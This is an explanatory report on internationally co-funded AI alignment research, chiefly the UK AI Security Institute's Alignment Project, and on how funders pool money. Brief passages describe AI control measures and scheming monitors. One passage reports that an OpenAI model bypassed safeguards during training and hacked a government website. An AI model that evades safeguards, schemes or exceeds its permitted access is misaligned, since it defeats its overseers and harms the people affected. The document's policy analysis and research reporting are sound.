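# Internationally co-funded alignment research: the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and similar programmes

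## What a co-funded alignment research programme is

In a co-funded alignment research programme, several funders, usually a mix of governments, charities and companies, jointly pay for research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as people intend. If the programme awards grants, the funders publish one call for proposals and choose among the applications, and the researchers stay in their own universities, institutes or firms. The main example is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched in 2025 with Canadian, philanthropic and industry partners.

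### Alignment and control

Alignment means making AI systems act as people intend, without unintended or harmful behaviour. If someone asks an AI assistant to get her inbox down to zero by Friday, an assistant that deletes every unread message follows her wording but defeats her purpose. An aligned assistant answers what it can, files the rest and asks her about the letter from the tax office. The mistake is easy to spot in an inbox but much harder in a system that runs for days on work its users cannot fully check. The AI Security Institute says on the Alignment Project's website that today's methods for training and controlling AI systems are likely insufficient for tomorrow's systems, and it points to signs from small experiments that advanced systems could act against the objectives their builders set.

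AI control means preventing an AI system from causing harm even if it tries to. A company that lets an AI agent pay its invoices can cap each payment at £500, require a manager's approval for any new payee and have a separate program check the log every night. These measures limit the company's losses even if it does not know whether the agent is working properly, making mistakes or trying to divert the money.

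Alignment and control can fail at the same time. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The hack was a failure of alignment, because presumably nobody at OpenAI intended it, and of control, because the safeguards did not stop it.

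The Alignment Project funds work on control as well as alignment. Under the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, a proposal is in scope if it asks how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions that they attempt (control), or how to design systems that do not attempt them (alignment).

"As people intend" doesn't specify which people. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment by the developer's intentions, because in practice developers limit what their customers can get a system to do. A chatbot that refuses to help a user build a bioweapon counts as aligned on this definition, since its developer wants it to refuse. Alignment in this sense lowers the risk of accidents, where a system does something nobody wanted, and of misuse by customers. It doesn't protect against a developer with bad intentions, and would make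 that developer's systems more dangerous. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, and research grants cannot solve it.

### Why markets and single governments may underpay

The usual argument for joint funding is that safety research is a public good, meaning that it is non-rival (one party's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can shut others out). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as global examples. A published method for detecting deception in a language model also has both properties. Laboratories in Toronto and Seoul can both use it, and if it makes a catastrophe less likely, people in countries that paid nothing are safer too.

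Suppose, for illustration, that a research programme costs £30 million and would give each of five countries £10 million worth of safety. The programme is worth funding because the total benefit is £50 million, but no country will fund it alone, because it would spend £30 million to gain £10 million. If all five split the cost equally, each pays £6 million and has a net gain of £4 million. More generally, where *n* countries each gain *b* from a programme that costs *c*, joint funding is useful whenever *c* is larger than *b* but smaller than *n* times *b*.

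The split is fragile, though. If one of the five countries stays out, the other four can cover the cost at £7.5 million each and still gain, while the absent country gets its £10 million benefit without paying. If enough countries stay out for this reason, the programme does not happen. Inside a country, the government solves this problem with taxes. AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the long-term consequences of AI, pointed out that no world government exists to do the same among states. A co-funded programme therefore relies on voluntary payments, and states are still tempted to stay out.

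Companies face a version of the same problem. A developer bears the cost of its own safety work, as Blomquist and colleagues note, but much of the benefit goes to the public.

But companies do pay for some alignment research, because a system that does what its developer wants is a better product. Guest and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers have used it to make models better at summarising text and more likely to turn down harmful requests. Governments don't need to subsidise work that improves products in this way, so the shortfall should lie in work that mainly reduces large-scale risks. Guest and colleagues offer three reasons why companies would neglect such work. Companies can't spend the same money on competing with rivals. They can quickly see from user reports and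 test scores whether a model has become more useful, but a fall in the risk of a rare disaster is hard to observe. And a developer may keep much of the profit from a system while bearing only a small part of the damage if something goes badly wrong.

This is an argument from incentives, and Guest and colleagues say they did not try to assess how far developers actually avoid the consequences of the risks they create. It still matters to a public funder, because a grant for work that a company would have done anyway may just replace the company's own spending.

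Whether the results are a public good also depends on how widely the funders share them. Some alignment findings help people build more capable systems as well as safer ones, and Blomquist and colleagues describe a tension between sharing safety advances and limiting the spread of capabilities with military uses. Guest and colleagues suggest that funders consider sharing such findings only with people who work on safeguards, though they concede that this goes against scientific openness and makes the work harder to check. Economists call research that circulates only among members a club good. Restricting results in this way would ease the free-rider problem, since a state would have to join to get them, but it would leave non-members less safe than publication would.

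In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, gave a different reason for working together. She said the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions. This seems right, but it is a reason to have many grantees, not many funders, since one rich funder could pay for a dozen independent teams.

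### The national institutes

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff. The government set it up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. The department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, as Say reported in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. A large part of the institute's work is testing new models, which developers let it access before release under voluntary agreements. In October 2026 these agreements covered Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Its staff also do their own alignment and control research, so the body that runs the grant fund has first-hand knowledge of the field.

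The Canadian AI Safety Institute (Canadian AISI) is younger and works mostly through other organisations. The Government of Canada announced it in *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), with an initial budget of C$50 million over five years and an office in the federal innovation department. In one of its two research streams, the National Research Council, a federal research agency, carries out projects that the government directs. *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada for its minister, reports 13 projects in this stream, on subjects including deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous AI agents.

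The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs the other stream, which is for research that scientists propose themselves. CIFAR is a registered charity in Toronto that brings researchers together across disciplines. The governments of Canada, Alberta and Québec fund it, along with foundations, individuals and companies (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). It has been a partner in Canada's national AI strategy since 2017. CIFAR puts the federal contribution for its stream at C$27 million, more than half of the safety institute's initial budget. Canada's money for the Alignment Project also went through CIFAR.

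The size of these budgets matters to the public-good argument. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column of September 2026, put UK AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, against $10 million for its US equivalent. The Canadian figure works out at C$10 million a year. In October 2026 the British government promised UK AISI a further £120 million, The Straits Times reported. The Alignment Project's first round totalled £27 million from all partners, less than half of UK AISI's annual budget on Mint's figure.

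So Britain could probably have paid for the round alone. Blomquist and colleagues allow that a state with enough resources and enough to gain may provide a public good whatever others do. (Mancur Olson called a group with such members "privileged".) Free-riding therefore cannot fully explain why Britain sought partners for a £27 million round. Britain is not home to any major AI developer, as The Indian Express noted, and partners can supply computing power, models and contacts with researchers abroad that a government cannot easily buy. Sharing costs would matter much more for a programme ten or twenty times as large.

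### Three degrees of pooling

States that want to work together on alignment can pool a little or a lot.

In **coordinated national programmes**, each state keeps its own budget, staff and choice of projects, and the states agree on what to study or test together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes works this way. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its members were Canada, the US, the UK, the EU, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Canada and Australia lead its work on AI-generated content, for which it published a research agenda in July 2025. Singapore and the UK have led joint tests of models in several languages, to which Canada contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. This work needs no common budget, but research missing from every national programme stays undone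 unless a member decides to pay for it.

With **shared grants**, several funders support one call for proposals. Researchers apply once, and the funders select projects through a common process. The funders may pay into a single budget or each pay for their own grants. Shared grants are easy to start and stop because a government can join with a modest sum and leave after one round. The Alignment Project uses this model but also has a national strand, as Davidson describes the Canadian money as specifically for Canadian research.

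A **joint laboratory** is one institution that several states own or fund, with its own staff and computers. Its founders have to agree on a site, a director and a budget for many years ahead. People were already proposing a "CERN for AI safety", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, when Guest and colleagues wrote in 2023.

### The Alignment Project in outline

- **30 July 2025.** UK AISI launched the project with over £15 million, as the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* set out. The Government of Canada (2025) gave the sum more exactly, as £15.9 million or C$29 million. Applications closed on 10 September.
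- **20 February 2026.** The UK government announced the first 60 grants, to projects in eight countries. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the new money at £12 million and the total at £27 million.
- **August 2026.** By the middle of the month the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that a similar programme was unlikely that year.

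In February the UK government described the £27 million as money available for research, but by August UK AISI said that over £27 million had been awarded to "over 60 projects".

People who run or evaluate these programmes face much the same tasks in much the same order. The partners have to choose a form of joint funding, bring in enough funders and settle who pays for what. They need a research agenda that directs money to work companies would otherwise neglect. They also need a way of selecting projects that handles conflicts of interest, because some funders build the systems being studied. The researchers need computing power and access to models. When results come in, someone has to judge them and find the money to keep the programme going. The remaining question is what work cannot be done through grants, and whether a joint laboratory could do it.

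## Choosing a form of joint funding: the programmes tried so far

Before several funders can publish a joint call for proposals, they must agree whose money pays for whose researchers. National research agencies in Europe have dealt with this for years, first through networks called ERA-NETs and now through "co-funded European Partnerships". The EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027 includes 22 of these partnerships, according to ERA-LEARN's *Guide On co-funded European Partnerships* (2026). ERA-LEARN is an EU-funded service that advises the agencies and publishes the standard definitions.

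### Common pots and virtual pots

In a common pot, all the funders pay into one budget. A central office pays the grants and checks on the projects, as ERA-LEARN's *Distribution and monitoring of funds* explains. The funders agree beforehand to accept the choices of a joint body, which picks the best proposals wherever the applicants live. An Austrian ministry may therefore pay for a laboratory in Finland. If that laboratory's project fails, all the funders share the loss in proportion to what they paid in.

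In a virtual pot, the funders share the call and the ranking of proposals, but each agency funds and monitors only the successful applicants from its own country. Each agency gives up some say over which of its researchers win, because it has promised to respect the shared ranking. In return, its money stays in its own country and it bears the risk of only its own grantees.

Governments mostly choose the virtual pot because it keeps money from crossing borders. *Joint programming in European science and technology policy* (Hünermund and Licht, 2016) cites a 2012 estimate that 80% of European joint programmes work this way. In a common pot, a country whose researchers win few grants subsidises the others, which is hard to defend to its taxpayers. Policymakers call the demand that each country get back roughly what it pays *juste retour*, or fair return. Hünermund and Licht add that a government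 in a common pot might cut its own research budget and rely on its partners' spending. Some countries might also have to change their laws to let a supranational body spend their money.

The virtual pot only partly solves the free-rider problem, because a government that pays nothing gets no grants for its researchers but can still use everyone else's published results.

The virtual pot also has a drawback. Suppose three funders run a call in which every project costs £1 million. Funder A has £3 million, funder B has £2 million and funder C has £1 million, but C's country has the strongest researchers. Reviewers rank the seven proposals they find good enough to fund. In the last column of the table, A and B have each moved £1 million into a shared pot and kept the rest for their own researchers.

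| Rank | Applicant's home funder | Common pot | Virtual pot | Mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | Grant | Grant | Grant from C |
| 2 | C | Grant | No grant | Grant from the shared pot |
| 3 | A | Grant | Grant | Grant from A |
| 4 | C | Grant | No grant | Grant from the shared pot |
| 5 | B | Grant | Grant | Grant from B |
| 6 | A | Grant | Grant | Grant from A |
| 7 | B | No grant | Grant | No grant |
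| Unspent | | £0 | £1 million (A's) | £0 |

The common pot pays for the six best proposals. C's researchers receive £3 million although C put in £1 million, while A's researchers receive £2 million although A put in £3 million. In the virtual pot, C runs out of money after the top proposal, so the proposals ranked second and fourth get nothing. B pays for the proposal ranked seventh, and A cannot spend its last £1 million because it has no more good applicants.

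The problem is worse when each project needs partners in several countries, since one empty budget can block the whole project. Hünermund and Licht give an example with six international teams and four countries that can each pay for two grants. A common pot would fund the top three teams. A virtual pot would fund the teams ranked first, third and fifth, because the first team uses up one country's budget and the second needs a partner from that country.

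In the DUT Partnership's *Joint Call for Proposals for Research and Innovation Projects European Partnership*, on the future of cities, agencies from 25 countries pay the researchers from their own countries, and every proposal needs at least three partners from three of those countries. If one agency pays late, everyone else on the project can be held up. A funder of alignment research can avoid most of this risk by letting a single university or institute apply alone.

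### How much the virtual pot loses

The best evidence comes from Eurostars, a virtual pot through which 33 countries gave research and development grants to small and medium-sized firms. It had €472 million for 2008 to 2013, a quarter of it from the European Commission.

It is usually hard to tell whether a grant helped a firm, because the firms that win grants are better to begin with. The virtual pot makes this easier, because one firm may miss out when its country has spent its budget, while a firm ranked just below it gets a grant because its own country has money left. How much money a country has left has little to do with how good a particular firm is, so economists can compare such pairs of firms and treat the difference in their later growth as the effect of the grant.

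Hünermund and Licht reported, from a working paper, that each job created through Eurostars's virtual pot cost 27% more than it would have in a common pot. With a fixed budget, this means a common pot would have created 27% more jobs. The journal version, *Estimating the causal effect of R&D subsidies in a pan-European program* (Czarnitzki and Hünermund, 2019), estimates that a common pot would have led to 53% more jobs and 48% higher sales. The estimated job loss thus roughly doubled between the two versions. Both versions favour a common pot, but the size of the estimated loss clearly depends on the method of analysis.

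Czarnitzki and Hünermund also found that the grants had no effect on jobs or sales on average, but did help firms with high-quality projects. This is why it mattered so much that, under the virtual pot, some of those projects went unfunded while weaker ones received grants.

Neither percentage carries over to alignment, because both concern jobs in small firms, but the same mechanism might apply. A virtual pot loses value whenever higher-ranked projects do more good than the lower-ranked ones funded in their place, and it loses a lot if a few projects produce most of the value. That seems plausible in alignment, where a single method that works could matter more than dozens of competent papers. But this loss depends on reviewers being able to recognise the best proposals in advance. If they can't, funding the seventh-ranked proposal instead of the second loses little, and governments may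 as well spend their money on their own researchers.

### Mixed pots and matched funding

In the example with three funders, the mix pays for the same six proposals as the common pot, although the funders pooled only a third of the money. A and B also know before the call opens that at most £1 million of their money can go abroad, whereas in a common pot all of it could. Eurostars might have gained from such a mix too. Hünermund and Licht describe a simulation in which the European Commission's 25% goes to the best remaining projects regardless of country, which avoids a large part of the virtual pot's extra cost.

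In European partnerships, the pooled part usually comes from the EU, and the national agencies have to agree how to share it. ERA-LEARN's *Distribution of EU financial contribution in cofunded calls* compares the options. Using the EU money to top up every national budget in proportion gives each agency a fixed return, but few projects may be funded. Giving all of it to projects whose home agency has run out of money usually funds as many projects as possible, but no agency knows in advance what it will get back. Agencies often split the EU money between the two uses.

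The 2026 guide gives an example in which five agencies each need €500,000 for their researchers' share of the winning projects, and the EU contributes €750,000, or 30% of the total. If the EU money were split equally, each agency would receive €150,000. An agency with only €200,000 of its own would then be €150,000 short, and another with €300,000 would be €50,000 short. The agencies instead agree to give €300,000 to the poorest of the five and €75,000 to the richest. Every project goes ahead, and the EU still pays 30% overall.

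Such gaps are common because agencies promise their money before the call opens, and so before they know how many good proposals their researchers will send. To help fill them, ERA-LEARN's *Mixed funding mode* recommends that agencies agree not to insist on equal shares. The guide also advises them to keep their internal rules as simple as possible, since an agency that belongs to several partnerships may have to follow different financial rules in each.

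With matched funding, one funder pays a fixed share of whatever the others spend. The EU does this in its co-funded partnerships, paying 30% or 50% of eligible costs. National agencies choose the projects, but the EU requires them to use its standard criteria, select in two steps and have an independent expert observe the process.

The national agencies bear most of the financial risk in this arrangement. The EU contributes in proportion to what the agencies actually spend, so if they plan to spend €70 million to draw €30 million from the EU, and one of them withdraws its €7 million, the EU contribution falls by €3 million. A grant also counts towards that contribution only if the project has finished, and the agency has paid and claimed all its costs, before the partnership's agreement with the EU ends, so an agency with a late project may have to cover the EU's share itself. Many partnerships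 keep a reserve fund for such losses.

Matching also favours whoever already has money. In the example, C has the best researchers but the smallest budget, so it would get the smallest match. A match also achieves little if the other funders would have spent the same sum anyway, and outsiders can rarely check whether they would have.

### A fund run by an industry body

Companies can also pool money through their trade association, which then makes the grants or hires someone to make them. The Frontier Model Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced one such fund, the AI Safety Fund, in October 2023 with over $10 million. The funders were the four companies, two foundations (Patrick J. McGovern and David and Lucile Packard), Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. No governments were among them.

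Such a fund has a conflict of interest, because the research may show that the funders' products are dangerous. At first the companies had an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, administer the money, but even then the separation was partial. Meridian announced at the launch that it would draw on the member companies' technical and operational expertise (*Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund*, 2023).

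The first round, in April 2024, went to researchers whom the fund had approached to work on measuring the capabilities and risks of the most advanced models. Under the rules in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the money could only go to research on deployed versions of such models. This restriction suits a fund for testing products but is a bad fit for alignment research. On a strict reading, it would exclude mathematical theory and experiments in which researchers train a small model to deceive to study how deception arises.

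The fund held an open competition for its second round, with calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agent evaluation and synthetic content. It received over 100 proposals and chose 11, which share more than $5 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025). A few of the projects appear from their titles to be about alignment or control. Apollo Research, for instance, is building monitors that detect scheming (an AI agent secretly pursuing goals of its own) from the agent's outward behaviour. Others address narrower problems, such as detecting artificial proteins that mimic biological threats.

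The Frontier Model Forum closed the last of these calls in January 2025 and named the grantees about eleven months later. In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was shutting down, and the Forum took over the fund itself. The Forum, an association of AI companies, now manages grants meant to support independent testing of its members' models. A researcher whose findings embarrass OpenAI would have to ask an association that OpenAI co-founded for her next grant, and this may affect which topics she chooses. This doesn't show that the Forum has steered any grant.

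The eight original funders raised a little over $10 million, which is small for a fund backed by four of the largest AI developers. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly scoped projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

### One funder decides for all

Some funders give their money to a partner that already has a working grants office. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran a programme this way with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million to regrant, a quarter of the programme's planned total. According to NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to award $20 million over two years, subject to the availability of funds, in grants of up to $1.5 million.

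This was a common pot in form, but NSF alone ran the peer review and decided the awards. Staff of the two philanthropic partners could observe the process, read the reviews without the reviewers' names and see the grantees' reports. They could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support. These rules protect applicants from favouritism by a donor and spare the donor the work of reviewing proposals, but they leave the donor with little influence once it has agreed to the text of the call.

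Open Philanthropy made its gift as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI, but many of the projects that NSF then funded are about robots, self-driving cars and power grids. The call did leave room for work on those risks. It listed systems "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures of interest and invited research on interpreting the internal logic of models. NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects in what the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, described as the programme's first year. Going by their summaries, two are specifically about generative AI: a Harvard project on its theory, and a UCLA and Illinois project on checking and enforcing safety constraints.

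The two sides may have wanted this result, and methods from robotics may help with language models. But a donor who cares about one kind of risk has to name it in the call, because reviewers will fund the best science that fits the text. This call was broad, and American engineering departments had plenty of good robotics work to propose.

The programme was also open only to universities and non-profit organisations located in the US, so it couldn't fund a strong group in Toronto or Oxford. NSF set two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and has since archived the call.

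### Separate budgets under one agenda

When the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met, in November 2024, its members announced over $11 million for research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The aim was to limit harms such as fraud, impersonation and sexual images made without consent. The network brings together ten governments and blocs, but each funder kept its own money and procedures, so the announcement did not create what could have been the first large multi-government fund for AI safety.

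The US National Institute of Standards and Technology itemised the pledges in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International…*:

| Funder | Pledge |
|---|---|
| US, through its foreign aid agency USAID | $3.8 million for one fiscal year |
| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | $1.42 million a year |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
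| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

These add up to about $11.3 million counting a single year of the Australian and Korean money, or about $16.7 million with all four Korean years, so the headline figure seems to cover only one year. It also includes money for other purposes. The American pledge was for building up AI research and safe use in countries that receive US aid, and synthetic content was just one part of that. The $1 million from the AI Safety Fund came from money that companies and charities had already given the fund, so anyone who adds up the announcements will count it twice.

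Three governments among the ten members made pledges. The others lost nothing by not pledging, because the network had set no contributions and had no joint call for proposals from which it could exclude their researchers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* is also not binding. Australia, Canada, France, the European Commission and other supporters use it as a reference when planning their own work.

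Separate budgets are the quickest form to announce, because no government has to change a rule or trust a foreign reviewer. Each funder decides for itself and carries only its own risk. But the agenda may have no effect on what anyone funds, because a government can count a programme it was going to run anyway as its contribution.

### Programmes with a single government behind them

The Canadian AISI and UK AISI have also funded research without partners. Canada's programme is CIFAR's, worth C$27 million, which Davidson describes as independently led. Independent leadership gives scientists some protection from ministers' short-term wishes. CIFAR has continued to make awards, including over $1 million in March 2026 for work on sociotechnical challenges in AI safety, which arise as much from how people and institutions use a system as from the system itself.

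UK AISI started with its Systemic AI Safety Grants, which it announced at the AI summit in Seoul. The grants were for work on how society can withstand AI-related failures in places like hospitals, energy grids and financial markets. UK AISI selected 20 projects and has closed the scheme to new applications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

The UK AI Security Institute opened the Challenge Fund on 5 March 2025, for grants of £50,000 to £200,000 on subjects such as cyber-attacks, the misuse of AI and ways to protect models from manipulation. Academics and non-profit organisations in the UK and abroad could apply. So a government can pay foreign researchers without foreign partners if, like the British government, it is willing to spend its taxpayers' money abroad.

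Having one decision-maker also makes it easier to decide quickly. UK AISI aimed to draw up a shortlist from brief first-stage applications within two to four weeks. Shortlisted applicants then had about two weeks to finish a full proposal with help from one of the institute's researchers, and a decision was due within four weeks after that. On this timetable an applicant would wait at most ten weeks, whereas NSF tries to answer within six months.

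Applicants to the Challenge Fund had to propose research that would not happen without the grant, but every applicant has an incentive to claim this about their project.

The Challenge Fund leaves researchers with considerable financial risk. UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report on agreed milestones, and considers advance payment only in exceptional cases. This protects the taxpayer if a project stalls. A large university can carry the costs for a month or two, but a non-profit with three employees and no savings may struggle to pay salaries.

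When UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, some of its staff had already run two UK grant programmes. Neither programme focused mainly on alignment, but UK AISI kept some of the Challenge Fund's methods.

### Where the Alignment Project fits

The Alignment Project is closest to a mixed pot. Researchers apply through a single call led by UK AISI, and the first 60 grants went to projects in eight countries, so most of the money can evidently cross borders. Canada's contribution is for Canadian research only, as in a virtual pot. Canada is a bit like funder C in the three-funder example, because its budget for the project is small but its AI research community is strong. If Canada's share can't cover all the good Canadian proposals, the other partners' money can pay for the rest.

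The AI programmes compared here are all much smaller than Eurostars. The Alignment Project is the largest of them and the only one in which several governments funded grants under a single call.

| Programme | Form | Size | Governments paying | Grants and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostars, 2008–2013 (not about AI) | Virtual pot with EU co-funding | €472 million | 33, plus the European Commission | Grants to small and medium-sized firms |
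| AI Safety Fund | Fund run by an industry body | Over $10 million | None | Two rounds, with 11 grants in the second; the rest is for narrow projects |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Common pot in which one funder decides | $20 million planned | 1 | 11 grants worth $10.9 million in the first year; call archived |
| Network of AI safety institutes, synthetic content | Separate budgets under one agenda | Over $11 million | 3 | Pledges of November 2024 |
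| Canadian AISI research programme at CIFAR | One government's money, run by a charity | C$27 million | 1 | Still making awards in March 2026 |
| UK AISI's Systemic AI Safety Grants | One government's grants | 20 projects | 1 | Closed to applications |
| UK AISI's Challenge Fund | One government's grants | £50,000–£200,000 a project | 1 | Opened March 2025 |
| Alignment Project | Mixed pot led by one institute | £27 million | 3 (UK, Canada and later Australia) | Over 60 grants; a similar programme unlikely in 2026 |

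## Bringing funders together and dividing the costs

The Alignment Project had ten backers when it opened for applications in July 2025, and six more joined in February 2026. Joining was easy because partners could choose what to give. At the launch, the UK government invited governments, philanthropists and companies to contribute research grants, cloud computing or venture funding for start-ups. A cloud provider could therefore give computing instead of cash, and a venture capital firm could invest in start-ups in the hope of a profit.

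### Who gave what

The official announcements list the backers in no particular order. The table groups them by type and gives the contributions they or their governments have disclosed. The division between charities and investors is approximate because no announcement identifies who supplies the project's venture capital.

| Type | Backer | Joined | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | UK AISI | Launch | Leads the project and pays grants; no separate figure |
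| Government | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main British research funder | Launch | No figure |
| Government | Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British agency for high-risk research | Launch | No figure |
| Government | Canadian AISI, through CIFAR | Launch | C$1 million (about £550,000) in grants |
| Government | Australia's AI Safety Institute | February 2026 | Nothing disclosed |
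| Company | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Launch | Up to £5 million in compute credits |
| Company | Anthropic | Launch | Computing resources; no figure |
| Company | OpenAI | February 2026 | $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) in cash |
| Company | Microsoft | February 2026 | "Support"; no figure |
| Charity | Schmidt Sciences | Launch | No figure |
| Charity | Halcyon Futures | Launch | No figure |
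| Charity | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | February 2026 | No figure |
| Charity | Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | Helps to administer OpenAI's grant; no figure of its own |
| Investor | Safe AI Fund | Launch | Presumably investment; no figure |
| Investor | Sympatico Ventures | February 2026 | Presumably investment; no figure |

The official lists name sixteen backers, counting the Canadian AISI and CIFAR separately, but some of them share a source of money. UK AISI, UKRI and ARIA all spend British public funds. The Canadian government pays for CIFAR's safety programme, so the two Canadian names represent one contribution. The separate sources are therefore three governments, four companies, and six charities and investors.

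Only three of these thirteen have publicly known contribution amounts. The Government of Canada announced its C$1 million on the day of the launch. At the exchange rate in its press release, this is about £550,000, or 2% of the £27 million total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts the company's grant at $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million. This is about 21% of the total and ten times Canada's contribution.

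Australia's share of the costs is unknown. The UK government named Australia's AI Safety Institute as a partner in February 2026, but the institute does not mention the Alignment Project in its own account of its work. The two countries have since agreed to carry out joint research under a memorandum. The Australian government's announcement, *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, describes the memorandum but does not mention a contribution to the project.

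The contributions of companies other than OpenAI are also described vaguely. The UK government said that Microsoft had pledged funding, but did not specify the amount or form. Anthropic announced that it was contributing computing resources, according to LatestLY's *Anthropic Joins UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project To Contribute Compute Resources*, but did not say how much. Digital Watch's *Alignment Project to tackle safety risks of advanced AI systems* names AWS and Anthropic as the two sources of cloud computing at the launch. The official lists include three of the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum, but not Google.

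OpenAI's and Canada's cash totals about £6.1 million, less than a quarter of the fund. Outsiders can't tell how the other £21 million or so was split between British taxpayers and partners, so it is hard to judge whether the coalition has reduced free-riding. If Britain paid most of it, its government partners have mainly added their names and contacts, but if charities and companies did, Britain got a large research programme cheaply. A public list of contributions would settle the question and show the next government considering joining what others regard as a fair share.

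The partners had different reasons to take part. Nora Ammann, a technical specialist at ARIA, said at the launch that she hoped for joint work on mathematically rigorous assurances for AI, which ARIA already funds through its own programme. Charlotte Deane, who heads the UKRI council for engineering and physical sciences, spoke of coordinating British AI research better. OpenAI argued that companies like itself are suited to work that needs the newest models and a lot of computing power, while outside researchers can pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans. It added that such ideas would matter most if today's dominant methods stop working as AI advances. These aims overlap enough for a shared call, but they would be awkward to combine under one budget and one set of rules.

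### From £15 million to £27 million

In European partnerships, the agencies commit their money before the call for applications opens, whereas UK AISI raised nearly half of its money after the applications had come in.

On 27 November 2025 Geoffrey Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, appealed for funders on the social network Bluesky. Irving (2025) wrote that he and the institute's alignment team had reviewed more than 800 applications from 42 countries and found about 100 of them very promising. The project was £13–17 million short of the money needed to fund those 100. By then UK AISI had missed its planned date of 19 November for giving applicants their answers.

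OpenAI supplied almost half of the £12 million in new money that the AI Security Institute announced in February 2026. Nobody has published how much of the other £6.4 million came from each of the remaining contributors, which include Microsoft, Australia, other new funders and any earlier backers who gave again.

A late appeal gives donors more certainty about the proposals they could fund. A company that joins before a call has to trust that good proposals will arrive, whereas in November UK AISI already had about 100 and had done much of the reviewing. OpenAI gave this as a reason for its choice. It said its grant would not create or influence a selection process (a promise that bears on conflicts of interest) and would let UK AISI fund more of the projects it had already vetted. If 60 projects share £27 million, the average is £450,000 each, and OpenAI's money would pay for about twelve.

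This approach makes applicants wait while the organisers look for money. A university department can usually keep a researcher on for another three months, but someone who planned to leave a job for the project may have to decide whether to resign before knowing if it will be funded.

The new money came close to the lower end of the funding gap Irving estimated, yet UK AISI funded only 60 of the 101 shortlisted proposals. His figures imply that about 100 projects would have cost £28–32 million, or roughly £300,000 each. At that price, £27 million should have paid for about 90. The funded projects may have been larger than average, reviewers may have rejected some shortlisted proposals on their merits, and some of the £27 million may not have been cash.

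### What the £27 million includes

AWS offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and the announcements are inconsistent on whether the total includes them. Davidson described the credits as additional to the original £15 million. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a set of answers published during the call, UK AISI told applicants that it had £15 million to distribute and a "substantial compute budget" with AWS and other providers. Both accounts suggest that the credits were separate from the £15 million. But the Government of Canada counted AWS among the investors behind the £15.9 million, and credits are the only contribution AWS is known to have made.

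The wording that applicants saw makes it more likely that the credits are additional to the total, in which case the whole package is worth up to £32 million. If the total includes them, the cash could be £22 million or less, because Anthropic's computing resources and perhaps some of Microsoft's support would also have to be subtracted.

Unlike cash, computing credits can't pay a salary, and a mathematician who works on proofs may have no use for them. If the provider gives away time on machines that would otherwise stand idle, the credits also cost it less than their face value, so adding them to cash overstates how much the partners have given up.

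It is also unclear when the money ran out. In February, the UK government said the £27 million was available. It also promised a second round for the summer, and in June the UK AI Security Institute still described the project as a fund of over £27 million. If the first round used up the whole fund, as the institute's August wording suggests, a summer round would have needed new money from the start.

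### Whose criteria and whose contract

All applicants to the Alignment Project filled in the same form on a British government website, after which the funders could treat them differently.

Under the rules in the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, a panel assessed full applications against common criteria, but each funder could also score them against its own. This binds funders less than a European virtual pot, in which agencies promise to respect a shared ranking. The institute has published no such promise from its partners, so a funder could apparently pass over a higher-ranked proposal and fund a lower-ranked one.

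Each successful project then needs a grant funding agreement between the host organisation (the university, institute or charity that employs the lead researcher) and the funder or funders paying for it. The British government uses a standard agreement that is not open to negotiation, but other funders could set their own terms. Researchers therefore applied without knowing who would fund them or on what terms.

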